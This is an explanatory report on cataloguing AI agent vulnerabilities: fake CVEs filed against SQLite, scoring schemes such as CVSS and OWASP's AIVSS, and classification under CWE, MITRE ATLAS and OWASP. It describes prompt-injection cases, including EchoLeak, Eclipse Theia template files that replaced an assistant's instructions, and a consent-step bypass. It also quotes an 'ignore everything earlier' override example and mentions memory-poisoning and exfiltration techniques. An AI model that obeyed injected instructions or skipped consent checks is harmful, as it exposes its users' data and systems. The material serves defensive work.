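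Berger traces the failure to MITRE's public submission form, which lets practically anyone describe a vulnerability and propose a severity score. The NVD, which had cut back its manual analysis since 2024, rated several of the flaws critical, and CISA, which also adds data to CVE records, agreed. Red Hat gave one of them the maximum score of 10.0 and reduced it a day later to 7.6, which is still high severity, although the bug did not exist. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the Dutch national cybersecurity centre also repeated a warning. No step required anyone to reproduce the bug.

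A wider JFrog audit covered 55 advisories from the same account and found that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug but had unverified CVE data. News coverage, such as *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), gave the total as 55 CVEs, but only some of the advisories had been published as CVE records. The evidence of fabrication is very strong for the six flaws that Berger describes in detail. The evidence that an AI wrote their advisories is somewhat weaker, since it rests on an AI-text detector and on mistakes typical of language models.

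SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp, learned of the fake CVE records from outside analysts. He posted a warning on 29 July and later confirmed that MITRE had never contacted the project (Hipp, 2026, *Fake CVEs against SQLite*). MITRE appears to have rejected all of the records on 31 July. The correction took only days, but other databases and scanners may already have copied them.

People in the field disagree about how much MITRE should have caught. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, writes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that CNAs handling other people's code rely on an honour system and often lack the money, software or technical details to verify a report. In the discussion that Hipp started, a participant replied that MITRE had assigned these numbers as an ordinary CNA and was therefore responsible for the records' accuracy and for contacting the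 supplier. Both can be right. Reproducing every bug would be expensive, but checking whether a file has 3,555 lines takes seconds, and an email to SQLite would have settled the matter.

A project can also become a CNA and control the CVE numbers for its own code. Hipp looked at the procedure and decided against it because he felt he already had enough process to deal with. People who write CVEs, however, can have strong incentives to do so. SQLite's developers complain on their page about CVEs that some hackers are rewarded according to the number and severity of the CVEs they write.

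Berger lists warning signs that a catalog could check for automatically. They include a flaw that the vendor's own security page doesn't mention, a missing link to the code change that fixed it, contradictory version data, and references to code that doesn't exist. The first sign would also flag real flaws that a vendor denies, so it should prompt a closer look rather than a rejection.

Invented flaws in agents would be much harder to expose. A hosted assistant has no public source code to compare with the report, and its vendor may have changed the model since the supposed test. A checker who gets no successes in 20 attempts can't rule out a flaw that works one time in ten. Catalogs therefore have good reason to ask for logs and trial counts at submission, when an honest finder still has them. False records may also mislead agents. Berger warns that a coding agent assigned to fix a fabricated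 CVE could search for the nonexistent function and make needless changes.

Records can also contain mistakes when every submitter is honest. In November 2026 MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had wrong publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027. Until then, anyone using these dates to measure how quickly attackers exploit a published flaw should check them against another source.

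### Maintainers and CNAs at the July 2026 forum

On 30 July, the CVE Program held an online forum on vulnerabilities discovered with AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many described duplicates, false positives and bugs with no security impact. Several said that obviously bad AI reports were being replaced by well-written ones that were still wrong, so a catalog can no longer treat good writing as a sign of a good report.

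Some participants said AI had improved the sample attacks they received, and teams used it to draft records and reproduce bugs. The survey drew on people who chose to attend a forum on the subject, nearly half of whom worked on receiving and validating reports, so it wasn't a random sample. It's good evidence of what overloaded teams are dealing with, but less useful for estimating what share of all reports are false.

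Stig Palmquist, who spoke about open-source maintainers, asked for only the detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem, because long AI-written submissions make even genuine findings hard to assess. Requiring a long list of agent fields conflicts with that request. The finder could put the affected version, entry route, effect and trial count on one page, and attach the logs for anyone who needs them. Several speakers also wanted each report to include a test or a proposed patch, so that the finder does more of the work.

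Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool in development that would have suited the SQLite case. It checks whether the files and functions in a report exist, assesses the claimed severity against the project's security policy, and writes a summary for a person to review. A similar tool for agents could check that the named model version and tools exist, but it would still need trials to establish that the attack works.

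### Labels for AI-assisted records

The public database GCVE (2026) has a rule for labelling records prepared with AI. The current version, 1.2, dates from June 2026. The publisher can label a whole record or a single field, such as the description. The label has four levels: no AI, AI assisting a human author, AI substantially changing or classifying the content, and AI generating it. For the last three, the publisher should also name the model and state whether a person reviewed none, part or all of the output.

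Labelling individual fields is sensible because an AI-written summary of a confirmed flaw carries a different risk from an AI-written claim that the flaw exists. In one of the rule's examples, a model classified a flaw's severity and nobody has reviewed the result. A security team could ignore that field and still trust the rest of the record.

The labels are recommended but optional, and GCVE tells readers that they don't guarantee correctness. They wouldn't stop someone who invents flaws for credit, since that person could omit the label or claim a full review. They're more useful for tracing honest publishers' errors. For example, if a model is found to invent product names, a database's maintainers could find every record labeled as having that field filled in by the model.

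### CVSS and OWASP's score for agents

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts judgements about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. The assessor considers whether an attacker can reach the system over the internet, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do anything. The assessor also rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates harm to connected systems separately, which suits agents because an attack can spread through their tools.

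Assessors can disagree about each setting, as Microsoft and the NVD did with EchoLeak, but a reader can see where they differ. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the CVE Program's forum that AI models may produce more useful assessments when they judge each setting against defined criteria than when they pick a number directly.

OWASP argues that CVSS misses the extra harm an agent can do by chaining actions together. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and was still current in July. The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

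- autonomy
- tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- persistent memory
- changing identity
- interaction with other agents
- self-modification

The sum of these factors goes into two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. As in CVSS, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9.0 or more are critical.

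In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent at a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. The CVSS score is only 6.9, partly because the attacker needs privileged access to the local network. The factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.3, and the final score is 9.2. That score is rated critical, which seems right for an attack that cuts off a city's water. But the assessors had set the CVSS ratings for harm to connected systems to "none", so part of the uplift may just compensate for a CVSS score that was too low.

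The formula also pushes most results towards the top of the scale. Under CVSS alone, OWASP's ten worked examples include three critical, three high, three medium and one low score. Under the formula, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP chose these scenarios to illustrate serious risks and assumed weak protections in all of them, so real findings might be more spread out. Under the same assumptions, though, the formula for any flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 becomes 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS, so a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 would be rated high, at 7.3.

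If the factors describe the agent and stay the same for all its flaws, AIVSS ranks flaws with matching threat and mitigation settings in the same order as CVSS, but in a narrower range of scores. It adds information about differences between agents, so a company could use it to see that a flaw matters more in an agent with production access than in one confined to a test machine. OWASP sometimes varies the factors by scenario, for instance by scoring tools as zero when they play no part in the attack, which can change the order of flaws within one agent. Two assessors could easily disagree about when to do that.

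When a flaw has a low CVSS score but a large uplift, OWASP usefully advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the flaw itself. An assessor could reach the same conclusion from the list of factors, without the final score.

The score is less exact than it looks. OWASP tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because a one-point gap doesn't represent the same amount of risk everywhere on the scale. But the formula adds ten rough ratings as if they were equal quantities, so a step from no autonomy to partial autonomy counts as much as a step from full logging to partial logging, although the first could matter far more.

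Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that most organisations could keep the scores current. OpenAI's Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the agent enough to require a new assessment, a team would have to rescore one flaw at least 15 times. The 3% is an assumption, and Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells monitoring software as an alternative to this kind of scoring. Keeping scores current is still difficult, because the factors depend on the customer's configuration as well as the vendor's release.

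### A catalog where almost everything is medium

*Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* (2026), a small public catalog from the Bawbel Security Research Team, lists 45 classes of attack on agents and their add-ons. It labels all its scores AIVSS v0.8 but calculates them differently from OWASP. It averages the CVSS score with the factor sum and then applies the multipliers. It also replaces two of OWASP's factors, context and opacity, with data access and external dependencies.

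With both multipliers at 1, the two formulas give very different results:

| CVSS score | Factor sum | AVE's average | OWASP's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.0, medium | 10.0, critical |
| 5 | 7 | 6.0, medium | 8.5, high |
| 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.0, high | 9.6, critical |

The last row uses the numbers from AVE's own sample record. The first row is the most worrying, because averaging gives the worst possible technical flaw a medium rating when the agent has few capabilities. A CVSS score of 10 already means an attacker can do severe damage, although the agent's limits might reduce the harm.

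Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle. A record is rated critical only if its two numbers average at least 9, and 40 of the 45 AVE records are rated medium. Destructive command execution, hidden instructions and memory poisoning all score 5.6. The severity labels would therefore give a team with time to address five problems almost no help in choosing them.

A better formula would only partly solve this, because CVSS describes a particular flaw in a particular system, while an AVE entry covers a whole class of attack. Memory poisoning might be harmless in a recipe assistant and disastrous in an agent that pays invoices, so any single score has to assume a typical agent. A shared catalog would do better to publish the CVSS settings for specific flaws, explain which agent capabilities make each attack worse, and let organisations score the ten factors for their own agents. A record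 that includes an AIVSS score should also give the inputs and the formula, since the label "v0.8" evidently isn't enough.

### Forecasting exploitation and reaching a decision

Severity scores don't measure how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, using data on past exploitation and the flaw's characteristics. It produced the 7% forecast for EchoLeak. Only a small share of published flaws is ever exploited, so even a rough forecast can save a team a lot of work.

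EPSS forecasts can be tested by checking which flaws attackers later target. Among many flaws with a forecast of 7%, this should be about 7 in every 100. An AIVSS score of 7.1 isn't a comparable prediction, so exploitation data alone can't show that it should have been 5. But EPSS covers only flaws with CVE numbers, which excludes AVE's attack classes and most flaws repaired silently in hosted agents. It also doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do to a particular company. Its forecasts for agents may be less reliable, since most past exploitation involved conventional software.

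Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. The user answers a short tree of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how badly it would affect the organisation's work. In the version used by CISA, the answers lead to one of four outcomes, ranging from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. OWASP is developing SSVC trees for agents to accompany AIVSS.

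| Method | Result | Most useful for | Main limit for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity from 0 to 10 | Describing what one flaw allows | Leaves out much of what a particular agent can do |
| AIVSS | Severity from 0 to 10, adjusted for the agent | Comparing the same flaw in different agents | Needs fresh inputs from each deployment |
| EPSS | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | Sorting a long list of CVEs | Excludes flaws without a CVE number |
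| SSVC | A decision | Choosing what to do about a flaw | Depends on each user's answers |

SSVC suits agents fairly well because it lets two users reach different decisions about the same record. For example, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools let a crafted prompt bypass the consent step before running code. A company whose agent reads public web pages and holds production credentials should update immediately, while a researcher running the tools on an isolated machine with no real data could wait for the next routine update.

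A decision tree doesn't rank flaws that end in the same outcome. If thirty flaws need urgent repair, the team still has to choose where to start, and EPSS or the CVSS settings can help. The answers also go out of date. If the researcher later connects the agent to a company's email, the same unpatched flaw may need fixing that day.

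## Sorting flaws into classes with CWE, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Sorting flaws into classes helps developers look for the same mistake in other products and defenders prepare for similar attacks, whereas a severity score or decision tree assesses one flaw at a time. Classes are therefore the part of a catalog most likely to help against attacks not yet recorded, provided different people sort flaws in much the same way.

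### CWE and its entry for prompt injection

CWE is twenty years old, and version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The weaknesses have four levels of detail: pillars, classes, bases and variants. Command injection (CWE-77) is a class because it covers any command language. CWE-78, a base below it, covers only operating system commands. Variants are narrower still and usually concern one language or technology. MITRE prefers that analysts classify vulnerabilities at the base level, which is specific enough to suggest how to find and prevent the mistake.

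Prompt injection has its own base entry, *CWE-1427*, under command injection. MITRE defines the weakness as building a prompt from outside data so that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. In MITRE's first example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker enters a number followed by an instruction to ignore everything earlier and write a pirate poem about parrots. The programmer can easily fix this by rejecting any input that isn't a CWE number.

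An email assistant can't use that fix, because its input may be any text. MITRE still rates the effectiveness of sanitising input as "High", which is hard to reconcile with its statement in the same entry that a model often has no way to recognise malicious instructions. In a second example, an agent's system prompt contains a secret token. MITRE claims that telling the model to refuse requests for the token significantly reduces the risk, then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is much better advice.

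MITRE also warns analysts not to use CWE-1427 for everything that involves a hostile prompt. Another class may fit better if the developer accidentally put sensitive information in the prompt, if the product took text from a third party it shouldn't have trusted, or if the attack is a jailbreak. The warning about third parties mentions indirect prompt injection, which is the main danger for agents. Yet the entry's description covers outside sources such as Wikipedia, and its references include a well-known paper on indirect injection. An analyst could therefore cite the entry for or against using CWE-1427 to classify an attack like EchoLeak.

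Few analysts have used this class so far. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 29 CVE records under it in mid-November 2026, whereas Girnus and colleagues counted 263 CVEs for agentic AI in 2025 alone. The 29 records cover quite different problems. In OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, a logged-in user can get the chat assistant to reveal its system prompt. In DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent, the flaw is in the function that finds a project's instruction files, and a published exploit uses it to run commands. The consent bypass in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is also listed under this class, although "missing authorization" (CWE-862) arguably describes the failed check better.

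In April 2026 MITRE gathered the weaknesses most relevant to AI into one view, *CWE-1448*. Only four of its 17 weaknesses are specific to AI:

- failing to handle images or other inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039)
- failing to check what a generative model produces (CWE-1426)
- building prompts unsafely (CWE-1427)
- choosing model settings that cause too many errors (CWE-1434)

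Version 5.0 left this group of four unchanged, according to MITRE's list of changes. The other 13 are old mistakes, such as letting a file path lead outside its permitted folder. MITRE notes that common weaknesses like these cause many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities. MITRE also lists "excessive agency", one of OWASP's AI risks, as another name for CWE-250, running with more privileges than necessary. Developers trying to prevent agent flaws may therefore learn as much from the older entries as from the new ones.

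### How a weakness gets into CWE

Anyone can propose a weakness by sending MITRE a form with contact details, a description of the weakness, related entries and references. The form doesn't require a minimum number of attacks or affected products. The CWE team then decides whether the proposal is suitable, in a process that MITRE's *CWE Content Development Repository* divides into four stages and 18 phases. MITRE's *Submission Guidelines* explain that newly discovered weaknesses can stall because the team would have to do original research. The team prefers base-level proposals, but MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form* says that its guidelines on the right level of detail are not well defined.

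Prompt injection took about 20 months to get a CWE entry. An outside contributor submitted material on it in March 2023, and another did so that August. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the main submission in June 2024. CWE's AI working group commented on it, and MITRE published the entry that November.

A more recent proposal, *Bypass of Human Authorization Controls* (cmullaly-mitre, 2025), concerns attacks that get around a person's approval, as in the Strands case. Its label on the team's tracker shows only that the team had acknowledged it. The submitter reported more than 20 such vulnerabilities in products including Claude, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Codex, but had not yet published any of them. More seriously, the proposal groups together mistakes that have the same result but need different repairs: bad configuration, loose text-matching rules, a model that misjudges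 when to ask, and approval messages that mislead the user.

MITRE describes this as a general difficulty in its notes on the AI view. It says that researchers have mostly studied attacks, and that it is still hard to separate common AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them. Assigning a flaw to a class also doesn't guarantee a remedy. For example, D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defensive techniques, links no defences to the weakness on its page for *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

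### Tactics and techniques in ATLAS

ATLAS avoids that difficulty because it is designed to catalog attacks. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting initial access or taking data out. Some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists case studies, such as the one on EchoLeak, and mitigations for techniques.

The ATLAS catalog has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for September 2025. By 27 May 2026, MITRE's data file contained 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). In August, EC-Council, a training company, reported 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. Its figure for techniques probably includes sub-techniques, so measuring the catalog's growth requires checking what each source counted.

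Since September 2025 every technique has had a maturity level that describes the evidence for it:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that it works in an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: testers have used it successfully in an exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

This is a lower bar than the one in Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, which describes the catalog as based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations. Including laboratory attacks makes sense if the aim is to prepare for new ones, and users can filter them out. But the levels don't measure frequency, since a single incident is enough for "Realized". A technique may also stay at "Demonstrated" because nobody has noticed the thefts. A defender who ignored everything below "Realized" would prepare only for methods attackers are known to have used.

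Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped write the first large group of agent techniques. The collaboration adapted material from Zenity's open-source catalog and produced 14 techniques and sub-techniques, by Zenity's count. One is poisoning an agent's memory so that its behaviour stays changed in later conversations. Another is finding out which events activate an agent, such as an incoming email. A third is getting the agent to send data out through a tool that can write, for example by hiding it in a customer record. These techniques are more useful to a defender than the general label "prompt injection" because each suggests a place to put a control or a log.

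In the same release, MITRE added "triggered" prompt injection, the sub-technique it later used for EchoLeak. EchoLeak had already been public for three months, and anyone classifying it in June 2025 would have had to choose "direct" or "indirect". A chart of injection types over time could therefore appear to show a change in attackers' behaviour when only the categories had changed.

### The OpenClaw investigation and monthly releases

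OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of incidents involving it, introduced by Sundar (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. The team matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the order of the steps. It then looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on. According to an unofficial reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, the investigation identified seven new techniques. The page also lists a case study of exposed OpenClaw control interfaces.

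Chokepoints, the steps that different attacks share, are probably the best argument for ATLAS as a defence against unfamiliar attacks. Suppose attackers have three ways to get hostile text into an agent, but all of them end with the agent running a shell command. A control on shell commands would stop all three, and any undiscovered route that ends the same way. The argument is weaker if the investigators drew their chokepoints from a single product, because an agent without a shell would need its own analysis.

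MITRE has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also describes a new process for outside submissions and a "rapid response" format for analysing major incidents. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, contributed to this phase of the work, which helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

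Faster ATLAS releases help only if other tools adopt them promptly. ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes* record an update from ATLAS version 4.9.1 directly to 5.5.0. Version 4.9.1 predates the agent techniques added in September 2025, so analysts relying on that product's copy of ATLAS didn't have them until the update.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP published its first list for agents in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than 100 contributors over a year to produce. A review board with members from bodies including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it.

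| Code | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights it shouldn't have |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other component contains a flaw or malicious code |
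| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that an attacker supplied or influenced |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Hostile material stays in what the agent remembers or retrieves |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through connected systems |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People accept something harmful because they trust the agent |
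| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended behaviour |

OWASP's list of AI agent risks covers more than attacks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes of tool misuse, so an honest user's badly worded request could count. This makes the list broader than CVE, which doesn't cover accidents.

The categories also describe different stages of one event. Goal hijack is often the cause, tool misuse is what the agent then does, and a cascading failure is the consequence. It is useful for a designer to consider all three, but an analyst who has to choose one category for an incident will have trouble. Two organisations could report very different numbers of goal hijacks only because one classifies by cause and the other by effect.

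### How OWASP ranked the 2026 language model list

The 2026 edition of OWASP's older list, for applications built on language models, came out around the start of September. The order below is from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
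| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Practitioners' votes alone determined the earlier rankings. For this one, the project tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail. The votes counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to Cyber Security News.

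Those weights leave the votes firmly in charge. As an illustration, suppose both measures run from 0 to 1:

Combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the most incidents could overtake it only if its own vote score were above two-thirds. Prompt injection, for example, kept first place despite few recorded incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Misinformation was among the most common risks in the incident data but rose only from ninth to seventh.

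OWASP had good reason to limit the influence of the incidents. Vulnerability databases omit many of the injections that vendors fix on their own servers, and they may record a successful injection as the data leak it caused. The public notices a chatbot's false answers much more easily. Classification errors could also matter, since misplacing one record in ten would put about 660 incidents in the wrong category. Still, practitioners may vote for the attacks they have read most about, so the votes aren't a neutral correction.

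The change to excessive agency is the most convincing. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, calls it the risk on which experts and the incident record agree most clearly. His company sells products for controlling agents, so he has an interest in its promotion. But expert opinion and incident records have different biases, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone.

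OWASP's list for ordinary web applications relies much more on data. For its 2021 edition, the project chose eight categories from test results that companies had contributed and two from a survey of practitioners, which was meant to catch risks that testing tools couldn't yet find. From the test results, OWASP calculated the share of applications with at least one instance of a weakness, so that one program with a thousand errors wouldn't dominate the results.

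The AI incident collection has no such denominator. Suppose it contained 200 incidents involving email agents and 100 involving coding agents. Coding agents might still be more dangerous if companies had deployed far fewer of them. To do the calculation it does for the web list, OWASP would need test results from many agents, including those that passed.

### One flaw under all three schemes

Eclipse Theia is open-source software for building code editors. Before version 1.71.0, an attacker could put prompt template files in a code repository, and those files replaced the AI assistant's system instructions when a user opened the repository. Combined with other chat features, this let the attacker extract data through an image link or run commands. The CVE record on GCVE describes the attack as indirect prompt injection.

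The record assigns two weaknesses, CWE-1427 and CWE-829. CWE-829 means that a product includes functionality from a source outside its control. It seems to describe the root cause better, because Theia treated a stranger's file as its own instructions. Even a model that perfectly separated system instructions from user input would have followed the file's instructions. MITRE's warning about untrusted third-party sources supports this reading. An analyst could still argue for CWE-1427, since the attacker's text became part of a prompt and the model couldn't detect that it was hostile, which is close to that weakness's definition.

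In ATLAS, the injection is indirect because it arrived in a file. It could also count as triggered, since nothing happened until the user opened the repository. The technique Modify AI Agent Configuration, which covers changes to an agent's configuration files, might also apply. But Zenity says that technique's effects last beyond a single agent, and these templates may have affected only one workspace. The image link may not fit Zenity's exfiltration technique, which requires the agent to call a tool, because the editor may have loaded the image itself.

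The OWASP lists offer the most candidate categories. Prompt injection and goal hijack both fit the start of the attack, and unexpected code execution fits one of its outcomes. The image link belongs under improper output handling. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, that category now explicitly covers software that automatically fetches content when displaying a model's answer. Someone who regards a downloaded repository as a component could also add a supply chain category.

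| Scheme | Likely choice | Reasonable alternative | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-829 | CWE-1427 | Whether the mistake was loading the file or building the prompt |
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection | Triggered injection, or a change to the agent's configuration | Whether to classify by route, timing or target |
| OWASP agent list | ASI01, goal hijack | ASI05, unexpected code execution | Whether to classify by cause or effect |
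| OWASP language model list | LLM01, prompt injection | LLM10, improper output handling | Whether the injection or the data's exit matters more |

The weakness a record lists affects how engineers fix the flaw. An engineer working from CWE-829 would stop Theia from loading templates from untrusted repositories, which closes this route completely. An engineer working from CWE-1427 might try to mark or filter the text, which a reworded attack could defeat. A record should therefore assign each class to a separate step of the attack and explain the choice in a sentence. CWE 5.0 makes this somewhat easier because MITRE can now mark two weaknesses as overlapping and state which aspects differ.

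### Measuring agreement between classifiers

Published measurements of how often people agree on the class of an agent flaw are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that they often disagree. A personal reference page, *Prompt Injection*, matches the attack to one ATLAS technique but six CWE entries. Analysts similarly disagreed about how to classify EchoLeak.

Conventional software has similar classification problems. In a 2026 podcast, MITRE staff discussed analysts who choose entries that are too broad or that MITRE discourages, and advised focusing on the underlying weakness rather than just the impact. MITRE bases its annual list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses on how common and severe they are in CVE data, so poor classification can change the ranking.

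A catalog could measure agreement fairly cheaply by having two analysts classify the same flaws independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each label 70 of 100 flaws "prompt injection" and 30 "something else", and they agree on 70 flaws. By chance alone, they would both choose "prompt injection" 49% of the time and both choose "something else" 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of flaws. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, which is poor despite the 70% agreement.

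The analysts should also compare the flaws they classified differently. If most disagreements involve the same two categories, the catalog's editors can redefine the boundary between them or merge them. They could then repeat the test on new flaws, since analysts may remember the answers to the old ones.

### Checklists and shared vocabulary

Critics of ranked lists worry that companies will treat them as compliance checklists. A company could install a filter for hostile prompts, mark LLM01 as covered, and remain exposed to any wording the filter misses. Critics also worry that the rankings reflect what people report more than what is dangerous, and the incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list gives this concern some support.

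MITRE researchers have found this problem with ATT&CK, the older catalog of conventional attack techniques on which ATLAS is modelled. Companies often colour in a chart of the techniques they can detect. *Blog Posts* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre within MITRE, describe case studies in which high coverage on such a chart concealed gaps. A technique usually has several implementations, and a rule that detects one may miss the rest. The centre now recommends measuring how many implementations a defence covers and how well it detects them. A team testing agents could likewise record how many different routes and wordings it tried under each category.

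Defenders of the lists can reply that a common vocabulary is useful even if the order is wrong. Bargury said the agent list creates "a shared language of the major risks". A buyer can ask two vendors how they handle memory poisoning and compare the answers, and researchers can combine records from different sources. One public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, already tags more than 7,000 entries with both OWASP lists and ATLAS. This argument is persuasive for conversations, where people can explain what they mean, but less so for statistics, because combined counts are less reliable when the people or programs assigning the tags apply them differently.

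The risk categories can be more useful than their ranking. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in 2026, the largest drop of any risk, so a team working down the list would reach it last. Yet both EchoLeak and the Theia attack could send data out because software automatically fetched a link in the model's answer. Blocking such requests to unapproved addresses is a well-defined engineering task that can stop the theft even when the model has followed an injection that no filter recognised. A team that began by asking how each of the ten risks applied to its own agent could find that fix early.

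## Who runs the catalogs and who pays for them

Anyone who builds patching, testing or reporting around a catalog depends on the organisation that maintains it. That organisation may have a stake in the content of its entries, and its funding can run out, a risk that CVE's users faced in April 2025. The table compares the main catalogs as of the end of 2026, including AVID, a non-profit database of AI vulnerabilities.

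| Catalog | Who admits entries | Who can overrule them | Who pays | If the money stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | More than 530 CNAs | The Root above the CNA | US government, through CISA | Old records stay online, but new numbers stop |
| NVD | NIST, which lists every CVE but analyses only some | NIST, if a user asks | US government | CVE records lose NIST's added data |
| CWE | MITRE's CWE team | MITRE | US government, through CISA | Existing classes still work, but new mistakes get no entry |
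| ATLAS | MITRE's ATLAS team | MITRE | MITRE and its partners | Copies survive but soon go out of date |
| OWASP lists | Volunteer project leaders | OWASP | Sponsors, members and volunteers' employers | The next edition may not appear |
| AVID | The non-profit's editors | The same editors | Donors and volunteers | Copies survive without new entries |
| Promptfoo's database | Promptfoo | OpenAI, its owner | OpenAI | OpenAI can close it |

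### Who controls CVE

CISA sponsors CVE, and MITRE runs it under a contract with the agency. CNAs make most of the daily decisions about which vulnerabilities get CVE numbers, and there were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A 24-person board meets regularly to discuss policy. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes the board as largely advisory and reports that MITRE makes the final decisions about how the program operates.

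The CVE Program's minutes for 2 September 2026 list three board members from CISA, one from MITRE and one from NIST. Others work for Microsoft, GitHub, Red Hat, Broadcom and CrowdStrike, all of which publish CVE records. These members know the practical problems well, but they also help set rules that their employers have to follow.

CVE Program minutes describe a dispute in August 2026 over a CNA that had been grouping several vulnerabilities into one record and cited rising volumes as a reason. Grouping saves a vendor work and makes its products appear to have fewer flaws, but it causes problems for customers, whose scanners need to identify each flaw separately. In September the board decided to prepare a binding rule that each number cover a single vulnerability, which the current wording only recommends. It also asked for a series of penalties for CNAs that break the rules, ending in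 removal from the program. Removing a large vendor would be awkward, because someone else would then have to number all of its flaws.

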